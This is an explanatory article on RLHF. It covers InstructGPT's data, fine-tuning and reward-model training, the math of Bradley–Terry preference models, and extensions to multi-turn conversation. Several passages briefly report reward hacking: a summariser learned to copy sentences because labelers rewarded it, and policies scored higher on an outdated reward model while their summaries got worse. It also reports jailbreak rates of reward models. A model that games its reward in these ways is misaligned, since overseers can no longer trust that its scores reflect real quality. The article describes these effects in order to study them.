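# Instruction-following RLHF: the InstructGPT method and its extension to multi-turn conversation

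## What instruction following is and where training on human preferences began

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a request made in ordinary words. For example, a model that follows instructions responds to a letter and the words "summarise this" with a summary rather than a second letter. One of the main ways to train this ability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and further training makes the preferred kind of output more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the models OpenAI produced by applying RLHF to a broad range of instructions. InstructGPT learned from one response at a time. Later researchers extended the method to whole conversations, usually with a second language model in place of the human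 user.

### Continuing a text and carrying out a request

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage of its training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The text someone gives the model after training is called the prompt. A model that has only been pretrained continues the prompt as if it were the start of a document.

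Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more instructions, for stories about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, began a story about a tired frog in need of a time machine. GPT-3's output was a reasonable prediction, because a web page with one writing exercise may well have others. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained such outputs to Axios as guesses at the pattern of a random web page (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

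Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate this failure, but they did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 did not always fail in this way. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options in the printed sample, but it answered the question in about half of all attempts. Users could also get it to answer by putting worked examples in the prompt, which made an answer the natural continuation.

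Much of the ability to follow instructions was already present in the pretrained model. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the new training as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Later experiments support this. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) tested fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Models fine-tuned on responses alone, without the instructions, still followed instructions, and even models fine-tuned on poetry would write a recipe on request. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) hints at where the assistant's manner comes from. It identified an internal direction that corresponds to the assistant character in two fine-tuned models. Pushing the pretrained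 versions of those models along this direction led them to describe themselves the way a helpful human might.

Pretrained models also differ a good deal in how often they answer a question instead of continuing the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that, among several models tested with no format added around the question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. GPT-3's trouble with the frog example therefore doesn't generalize to all pretrained models. But a model that answers may still not answer well, because next-token prediction doesn't reward it for writing the answer the reader would prefer. Training a model to write that answer requires some record of what readers prefer.

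### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. The score is called the reward, and the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation is its policy. An episode is one complete run of the task. In a chess program, the policy picks moves, an episode is a game, and the reward is the game's result. When the system is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible response a probability in a given context.

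All this requires someone to specify the reward. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward for this task, and a rough formula can encourage behaviour that scores well but doesn't produce a properly scrambled egg. A person could give the rewards directly, but the learning algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

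The 2017 team's way out was to learn the reward as well. People watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the policy trained against the network's score. For two clips σ¹ and σ², the predicted probability that a person prefers σ¹ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

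where o is what the system observes at a given moment, a is the action it takes, and r̂ is the network's estimate of the reward for that moment. Equal totals give a probability of 50%. If one clip's total is higher by a single point, the formula has people choosing it about 73% of the time. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the gap between two ratings standing for the chance that one player beats the other. Training adjusts r̂ until the predictions fit the choices that people actually made.

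With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback beat the same kind of training on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. The Q*bert policy never learned to beat the first level. Most tellingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a task with no existing score, from 900 comparisons that took people less than an hour.

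But the method needed new comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the beginning, in a test with synthetic labels, the reward network captured only part of the true reward. A Pong player trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The basic idea was older than 2017. Christiano and colleagues credit Riad Akrour and others, who had learned rewards from preferences on far smaller problems and had asked people to compare complete runs. Using short clips instead yielded about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

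*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The policy now wrote text, and labelers (people paid to judge it) picked the best of four samples. Ziegler and colleagues also added a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the original model. Their first tasks were to continue a book excerpt in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labelers judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original on 88% of excerpts for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive style.

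Summaries were harder. With 60,000 labels, labelers chose the model's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones 96% of the time, but this result was misleading. The model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and a baseline that only copied the first three sentences beat it 55% to 45%. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler in a hurry can easily check for copying. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. Of 30 summaries, 26 contained only statements that the post supported, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Still, the policy had learned what the labelers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers intended. A coding error showed this more crudely by flipping the sign of the reward. Because the instructions gave very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model learned to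 write only such text while the team slept.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, attributed the copying to flaws in data collection. The 2019 team had collected many of its labels while the model was training, which made poor labeling hard to catch. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent labelers large batches of comparisons, trained them, gave them regular feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

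Training on 64,832 such comparisons produced the result that made the case for the method. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated reference summaries. The feedback models had some advantage because they wrote longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their preference rates by only about five percentage points. A more serious limitation is that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect a comparable amount of high-quality human demonstrations for the imitating models. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning from preferences beat imitating summaries written by Reddit users, but it leaves open how much careful demonstrations, collected with the same amount of labor, would have narrowed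 the gap. Also, when the researchers optimized a policy hard enough against an earlier version of the reward model, its summaries got worse while their predicted scores rose.

### What InstructGPT changed

InstructGPT used almost the same RLHF method, which OpenAI itself called an existing technique, but applied it to a wider range of prompts. Most came from customers, who entered them in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Summarisation, the whole subject of the 2020 study, made up 4.2% of them. Open-ended writing made up 45.6%, and the rest included brainstorming and chat. This breadth made the labelers' judgments less reliable. A labeler can check a summary against the post it summarises, but has to guess what a stranger wanted from a prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess may be wrong.

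Other teams were fine-tuning models on public datasets at the time. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) used templates to rewrite 62 datasets as instructions for a model named FLAN. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) did much the same for a model named T0, with prompts from 36 contributors. Both models learned to reproduce the answers in the datasets, and neither was trained on human preferences. Such datasets lean towards tasks that a computer can grade automatically, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

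The InstructGPT method has three steps. First, labelers write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developers train GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Second, the developers sample several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned models, labelers rank them from best to worst, and the developers train a separate reward model to give higher scores to higher-ranked responses. Third, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3, now called the policy. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher scores, with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. The developers can then repeat the last two steps with responses from the new policy.

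### One response or a whole conversation

During reinforcement learning in InstructGPT, the policy receives one prompt and writes one response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where one pull has no effect on the next. In the 2017 training, actions did affect what came next. A simulated robot that leaned too far at one moment had to cope with the lean at the next, and the policy learned from what followed. Episodes lost these later consequences when the training moved to text, before InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues used a single prompt and a single continuation per episode, and Stiennon and colleagues ended each episode with the last token of the summary.

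In a conversation, a response affects later turns, where a turn is one message by the user or the assistant. A prompt can already contain several turns, because a chat system joins the messages into one long text with markers for who is speaking, as RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains. Chat made up 8.4% of InstructGPT's prompts. Training on such a prompt is still single-turn RLHF, since the episode ends after the next response. In multi-turn RLHF, the episode is the whole conversation, and each response gets credit for what it leads to. For example, a clarifying question may be worth little as an answer but earn a lot of credit for leading to a better response two turns later.

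But someone has to write the user's replies. Christiano and colleagues needed only a few hours of human time because a physics simulator and an Atari emulator computed the consequences of every action, and people only had to judge the results. In a conversation, the consequences are whatever a person writes back. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that it is hard even to define the goal of a dialogue without the human participant. Researchers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that writes the user's turns during training or testing. One way to make one is to ask an ordinary assistant model to play the part. Another is to use a model that has had only pretraining. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives such a model the transcript of a person's conversation with a chatbot, without any instructions, and ends the transcript at the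 label that opens the user's next turn. The model continues the text, as GPT-3 did with the frog prompt, and so writes the user's next message.

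## Prompts, demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning in InstructGPT

To train GPT-3 by imitation, OpenAI needed instructions like the ones people would give, and good responses to them. Its existing customers were a poor source of instructions because they had adapted their prompts to a model that continues text. Someone who wanted names for a baby boy might type a heading, two names and the number 3, and let GPT-3 continue the list.

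### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write the first prompts, which were of three kinds. For plain prompts, labelers made up any task, aiming for variety. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as an instruction to judge the sentiment of tweets followed by tweets marked positive or negative. For user-based prompts, they worked from the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A separate labeler first rewrote these applications as vague task descriptions to remove anything that could identify the applicant.

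OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. Most later prompts were real instructions from customers who tried the model in the Playground. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI alerted them that it might train on their prompts. It left out prompts sent by customers' own products because informed consent was harder to get for those prompts.

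The researchers then removed near-duplicate customer prompts by looking for ones that began with the same long stretch of text, which catches a customer who keeps pasting new data into one template. They kept at most 200 prompts per user ID (the appendix puts the limit at roughly 200 per organisation), so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate. They also split the data by user, so that no customer in the training set appeared in the validation or test sets. With a random split, one company's template could have appeared in both the training and test sets, and a model could have scored well because it had trained on that template. Finally, they removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information.

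This left three training sets, one for each step of the method:

| Training set | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, but these were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers turned a single instruction with several worked examples into multiple training examples by putting different worked examples in the prompt. Labeler-written prompts in the SFT data, often with worked examples included, had a median length of 324 tokens, while their demonstrations had a median of only 18, or about a dozen words. For customer prompts, the medians were 67 and 39. Much of what GPT-3 learned to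 imitate was therefore short answers to long prompts.

### What the prompts asked for

The published breakdown of uses covers the reward model's prompts, though Ouyang and colleagues report that the PPO prompts were similar. Open-ended writing was the most common use, followed by open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). More than 96% of the data was in English.

A chat prompt could include a whole earlier dialogue. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt describes a friendly AI assistant, includes an exchange of greetings and a user's request to cancel a subscription, and ends with the label for the assistant's next line. Another introduces a sarcastic chatbot named Marv, shows him grudgingly answering two questions, and ends after a third question. Chat prompts averaged 386 tokens, about three times the average for open-ended writing prompts.

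The labeler wrote only the next response, however long the dialogue was. In the subscription example, a labeler could have the assistant ask which subscription the person meant, but had to rely on intuition about how the conversation would go after that.

### The labelers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Earlier RLHF projects had dealt with summaries and stylistic continuations, whereas customers' prompts sometimes touched on sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates with four criteria:

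- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model outputs
- how well they responded to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective. They used the fourth criterion to get a team with broad coverage, because they could not legally hire people by demographic group. Two of the four criteria measured agreement with the researchers, so the people who wrote the demonstrations tended to share OpenAI's judgment before they had read any instructions. The researchers kept the team small so they could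 train its members and answer their questions in a shared chat room.

The labelers judged whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question they meant to ask and asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing. A truthful output doesn't invent facts or mislead, and a harmless one doesn't harm people, property, institutions or the environment.

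These criteria can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something harmful. Labelers' instructions prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness for most tasks in the final evaluation. Evaluators could still prefer the more helpful of two outputs, but only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that evaluators ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

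Ouyang and colleagues say that the evaluation criteria were the ones they cared about. They trained on a different order of priorities because they hadn't worked out when a model should refuse, which depends on the application. For example, toxic text is harmful in a chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity detector. A model trained to refuse might also start refusing innocent requests.

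A model trained on data that puts helpfulness first learns to comply. In most cases the models follow an instruction even if the result could do harm, which the researchers describe as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. The evaluation instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a model trained with those priorities might have scored higher.

### Training on the demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining, applied to the labelers' responses. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces, as a sum with one term for each token of the demonstration:

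$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

where x is the prompt, the y's are the T tokens of the demonstration in order, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the model gives the labeler's next token a probability of 90%, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 1% it adds about 4.6. Developers usually count only the tokens of the response, so the model isn't trained to write the prompt.

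Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through all the demonstrations. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, this took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The responses kept improving with further epochs, according to both the reward model and human raters, even though the validation loss, measured on held-out demonstrations, began to rise after the first epoch. A rising validation loss is normally a sign of overfitting, in which the model learns the details of its training examples at the expense of new ones, so researchers usually stop training at that point.

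Validation loss measures how much probability the model assigns to one labeler's exact words. A request can have many good answers, so a model that concentrates its probability on one wording is penalised heavily wherever the labeler chose another. This penalty doesn't affect users, who see only the response. The researchers therefore chose the final SFT model by its reward model score on the validation prompts, which predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

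That choice made the first step of the method depend partly on the second. The reward model learns from human rankings, so rankings had already influenced which SFT model became the baseline for the later comparisons. Reinforcement learning started from a separate model, not the 16-epoch one. This model was trained on the demonstrations for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in, because the mix helped the later PPO training a little. The final results did not seem very sensitive to the choice.

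Later experiments have also found that output quality can improve while validation loss rises. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They held the total number of training updates fixed and varied how often the examples repeated. One model, Olmo3-7B, averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Validation loss rose with repetition. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers. Single-epoch models completed 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% for 32-epoch models.

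Repeating the training data can do harm that such tests don't detect. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on four commercial tasks with 5,000 examples each. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs, while scores on the trained task held steady or rose through eight epochs. But general instruction following got worse in about half of the cases. In one of the worst, a model's score on IFEval, a test of whether responses obey explicit constraints, fell from 0.78 before this training to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. InstructGPT's demonstrations were far more varied, which may have protected it. Still, a developer who ignores validation loss needs some other measure that covers everything the model should still be able to do, not just the trained task.

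### Demonstrations written by models

Few developers now rely on labelers to write most of their demonstrations. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for information and write reports, describes hand-collected expert examples as costly and hard to scale. It identifies two substitutes. Developers can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, which is called distillation, or train a model repeatedly on its own output.

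Labelers wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, but models often write the responses used to train newer models such as Olmo 3, which is openly documented. Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data has 2.1 million examples, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Of these, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. Real users still supply many of the prompts, as OpenAI's customers did for InstructGPT, but *Olmo 3* (2025) reports replacing the responses written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

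Amazon researchers commissioned no new human annotation for Rufus-Air, a model they released in 2026 (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They combined 17 public datasets into 9.01 million examples, many with responses by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and trained on them for three epochs. The responses contain 27 billion tokens, compared with roughly 600,000 in InstructGPT's demonstrations, estimated from their average lengths. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work demonstrated, as mathematics and coding-agent examples, with their long chains of reasoning and tool use, account for nearly half of the tokens in Rufus-Air's data. General chat accounts for 12%.

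In some projects, models write the tasks as well as the worked solutions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 to write both for its family of open models. It also applied supervised fine-tuning to three of the models after reinforcement learning rather than before it.

Model-written demonstrations need quality control, just as OpenAI had to screen and supervise the labelers who wrote its demonstrations. In O'Neill and colleagues' method, a model drafts a response, an evaluator grades it and explains any failure, and the model revises the draft until it passes. This makes the data very consistent, but it also makes the evaluator's standard the training target, so a good score from the same evaluator afterwards is weak evidence of quality. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a more targeted approach, in which a preliminary model finds the decisions that probably went wrong in failed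 attempts at a task. The developers then generate similar situations and add corrected actions to the training data.

It is less clear how good the demonstrating model has to be. When Kopiczko and colleagues used solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters, quadrupling the training budget raised the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%. With solutions from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best share fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. Yet training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems. These experiments tested mathematical reasoning, where a wrong solution can still contain many useful steps. The result probably doesn't carry over to requests for advice, where the user needs the response itself.

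Today's datasets also contain far more conversation than InstructGPT's. The examples in Rufus-Air's data contain 66.7 million turns, including instructions to the model and tool results. But Chang and colleagues split each dialogue into separate examples, one for each completed response and any tool use leading up to it, with the earlier turns as context. The user's messages are already recorded, so nothing the model writes during this training can change them.

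## How the reward model is trained from rankings

Demonstrations give GPT-3 examples to imitate, but they don't provide a way to score the responses it then writes. The researchers train a reward model on labelers' rankings to score those responses.

### From a ranking to a score

For each prompt, the InstructGPT researchers sampled four to nine responses, mostly from the SFT models and some from policies already trained with PPO. A labeler rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses from best to worst. The instructions encouraged ties for responses of similar quality.

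A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a winner and a loser unless the two are tied. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so a labeler who has already read nine responses can supply many comparisons with little extra work. The 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

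The reward model is a GPT-3 model. The researchers replaced its last layer with one that turns the network's internal state into a single number, the score r for a prompt and response, instead of a probability for each possible next token.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

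$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, so developers write each strength as p = eʳ, where r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's strength then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is thus the log odds of preference, meaning the logarithm of the probability that i wins divided by the probability that it loses. Christiano and colleagues' formula for video clips has the same form, with a clip's total reward as its score.

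Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For one prompt x with K ranked responses, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where the sum covers all K(K−1)/2 pairs, and y_w and y_l are the winner and loser of each pair.

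Suppose a labeler ranks four responses and the reward model scores them, in the labeler's order, 2, 1, 0 and −1. The six pairs have three different gaps:

| Gap between scores | Number of pairs | Predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss per pair if it wins | Loss per pair if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.049 | 3.049 |

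The reward model orders every pair the same way the labeler did. The six losses add up to 1.242, so their mean is 0.207. A reward model that gave all four responses the same score would have a mean loss of 0.693.

If the labeler had put the top two responses the other way round, one pair with a gap of 1 would be reversed and the mean loss would rise to 0.374. If the labeler had instead swapped the best and the worst, five of the six pairs would be reversed and the mean loss would be 1.707. Each reversed pair adds its gap to the total loss, so confident errors increase the loss most. They also produce the largest corrections, because training pushes two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave to the ordering the labeler rejected. A labeler's slip can therefore move the scores a lot if it contradicts a confident prediction.

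### Overfitting, model size and the zero point

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text eight separate times in that pass. They had found that the reward model tends to overfit after one epoch, and a pass through the shuffled pairs had the effect of several.

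If a labeler compared two responses only once, widening the gap between their scores in the winner's favour always lowers the loss, however wide the gap already is. With enough repetition, the reward model can become almost certain about a preference that one person expressed once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) addresses this by updating the labels as well as the model. After each epoch, it moves the labels towards the reward model's own predicted probabilities, so the scores of rarely seen responses change little.

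InstructGPT treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so they contributed together to one parameter update. The reward model then processed each response only once, which meant nine texts rather than 36 pairs for a prompt with nine responses. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons also improved substantially. Training lasted one epoch, with 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons in each batch.

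The researchers used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could potentially reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. This was a problem because they also used a copy of the reward model to initialize PPO's value function, a network that predicts the reward a response will end up with. The larger networks would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably and led to equally strong policies.

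Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted all the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, and training does not set a zero point. After the shift, a positive score means that a response scored higher than the average demonstration. But the loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so a score of 1 may not mean the same thing on two different prompts.

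### How well the scores predict people's choices

Labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, hired from the same two companies but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher figure is a little surprising because OpenAI had screened the first group partly for agreement with its researchers.

To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four, holding out a different group each time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences in the training groups and 69.6% in the held-out group. The paper's appendix swaps these two figures. The drop of about three percentage points suggests that most of what the models learned was shared across labelers. However, the held-out labelers had gone through the same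 screening and instructions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the scores would fit the public's preferences.

The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% is close to the 72.6% rate at which labelers agree with each other, but a reward model could probably do better. If every labeler picked the majority's choice with the same probability on every comparison, independently of the others, that probability would have to be about 84% to produce the 72.6% agreement rate. A model that always identified the majority's choice would then match a given labeler's choice about 84% of the time.

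Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use remembered facts about their users, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The team then tested its models only on pairs where people had called one response much better, because slight preferences were too unstable. The 68.0% figure is rough because it comes from so few comparisons, but it suggests that even a reward model with a separate score for each person could not match everyone's choices.

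People often disagree for systematic reasons, though. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most cases came from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the response. Two labelers who understand a vague request differently will disagree even if both read carefully. The Bradley–Terry loss treats their disagreement as evidence that the two responses are close in quality, just as it would if one labeler had been inattentive.

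### The assumptions behind a single score

Applying the Bradley–Terry model to human annotations assumes that each response to a prompt has one fixed value, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. Under this assumption, choices can be noisy, but a response's value can't depend on who is choosing or on the response it is compared with.

This condition is stronger than transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, so that each result has log odds of 0.85. Under Bradley–Terry the log odds add up, so A has to beat C with log odds of 1.69, or 84% of the time. With any other figure, no set of scores fits exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that exact scores exist only if the log odds sum to zero around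 every cycle of comparisons. If C instead beat A 70% of the time, the best fit would give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair, even though people had a clear preference in each.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. InstructGPT's data could hardly reveal a cycle in any one labeler's preferences, because labelers had to put responses in order and so could not report one. Bradley–Terry scores can also fit the rankings well without measuring quality. If labelers consistently prefer concise answers or familiar formats, the scores can reflect that preference, and the reward model will learn it.

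An invented case can test the assumption that labelers share the same preferences. A user asks for medical advice, and the policy produces three responses: a direct answer, a caveated answer, and a suggestion to see a doctor. Of 100 labelers, 60 rank them in that order. The other 40 care more about caution and rank the caveated answer first, the suggestion to see a doctor second, and the direct answer last. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for the caveated answer, 1.24 for the direct answer, and 0 for the suggestion to see a doctor.

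| Comparison | Labelers who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer over caveated answer | 60% | 42% |
| Direct answer over seeing a doctor | 60% | 78% |
| Caveated answer over seeing a doctor | 100% | 82% |

The direct answer beats both alternatives head to head, but the caveated answer gets the highest score, so reinforcement learning would push the policy towards it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, given unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins. In this example, the Borda count is 70% for the caveated answer, 60% for the direct answer and 20% for the advice to see a doctor. Borda count is an old voting rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social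 Choice* (2026) lists as one of its known defects that it can fail to elect an option that beats every other option head to head.

The result depends on the third response, though one could defend it because nobody ranks the caveated answer last. If the policy had produced only the first two responses, the direct answer would have scored higher, since labelers would have chosen it 60% of the time. The other responses the researchers sample can thus affect which of two answers the reward model scores higher.

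Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers are in this group, a response that mentions the grant scores 1.39 points lower than one that leaves it out. The difference would be the same whether the information was a minor convenience to the other 20% or decided whether they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that sees only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, however much data it has. They also warn that a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

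Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by the fitted scores a "mythical user" and analyse how badly real users can fare when a policy is trained to please that person. They divide the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by the average that RLHF achieves. In the worst case, this ratio is at least about β, which measures how reliably each user picks the response they value more. When the policy must also stay close to its starting point, as in InstructGPT, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β. These bounds are for the most unfavourable populations and are not estimates for OpenAI's labelers. Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison, but methods that learn preferences without a scalar reward can keep the worst-case ratio to about β/2.

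Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of mixed criteria using a public dataset from Anthropic, in which labelers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response out of a model. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher than the safe one in 52.4% of cases, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. The figure was 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels, which received no information about which criterion each label reflected.

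One remedy is to train the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. Developers can also treat a wide range as a sign that people probably disagree about a response, or that the criteria for judging it probably conflict.

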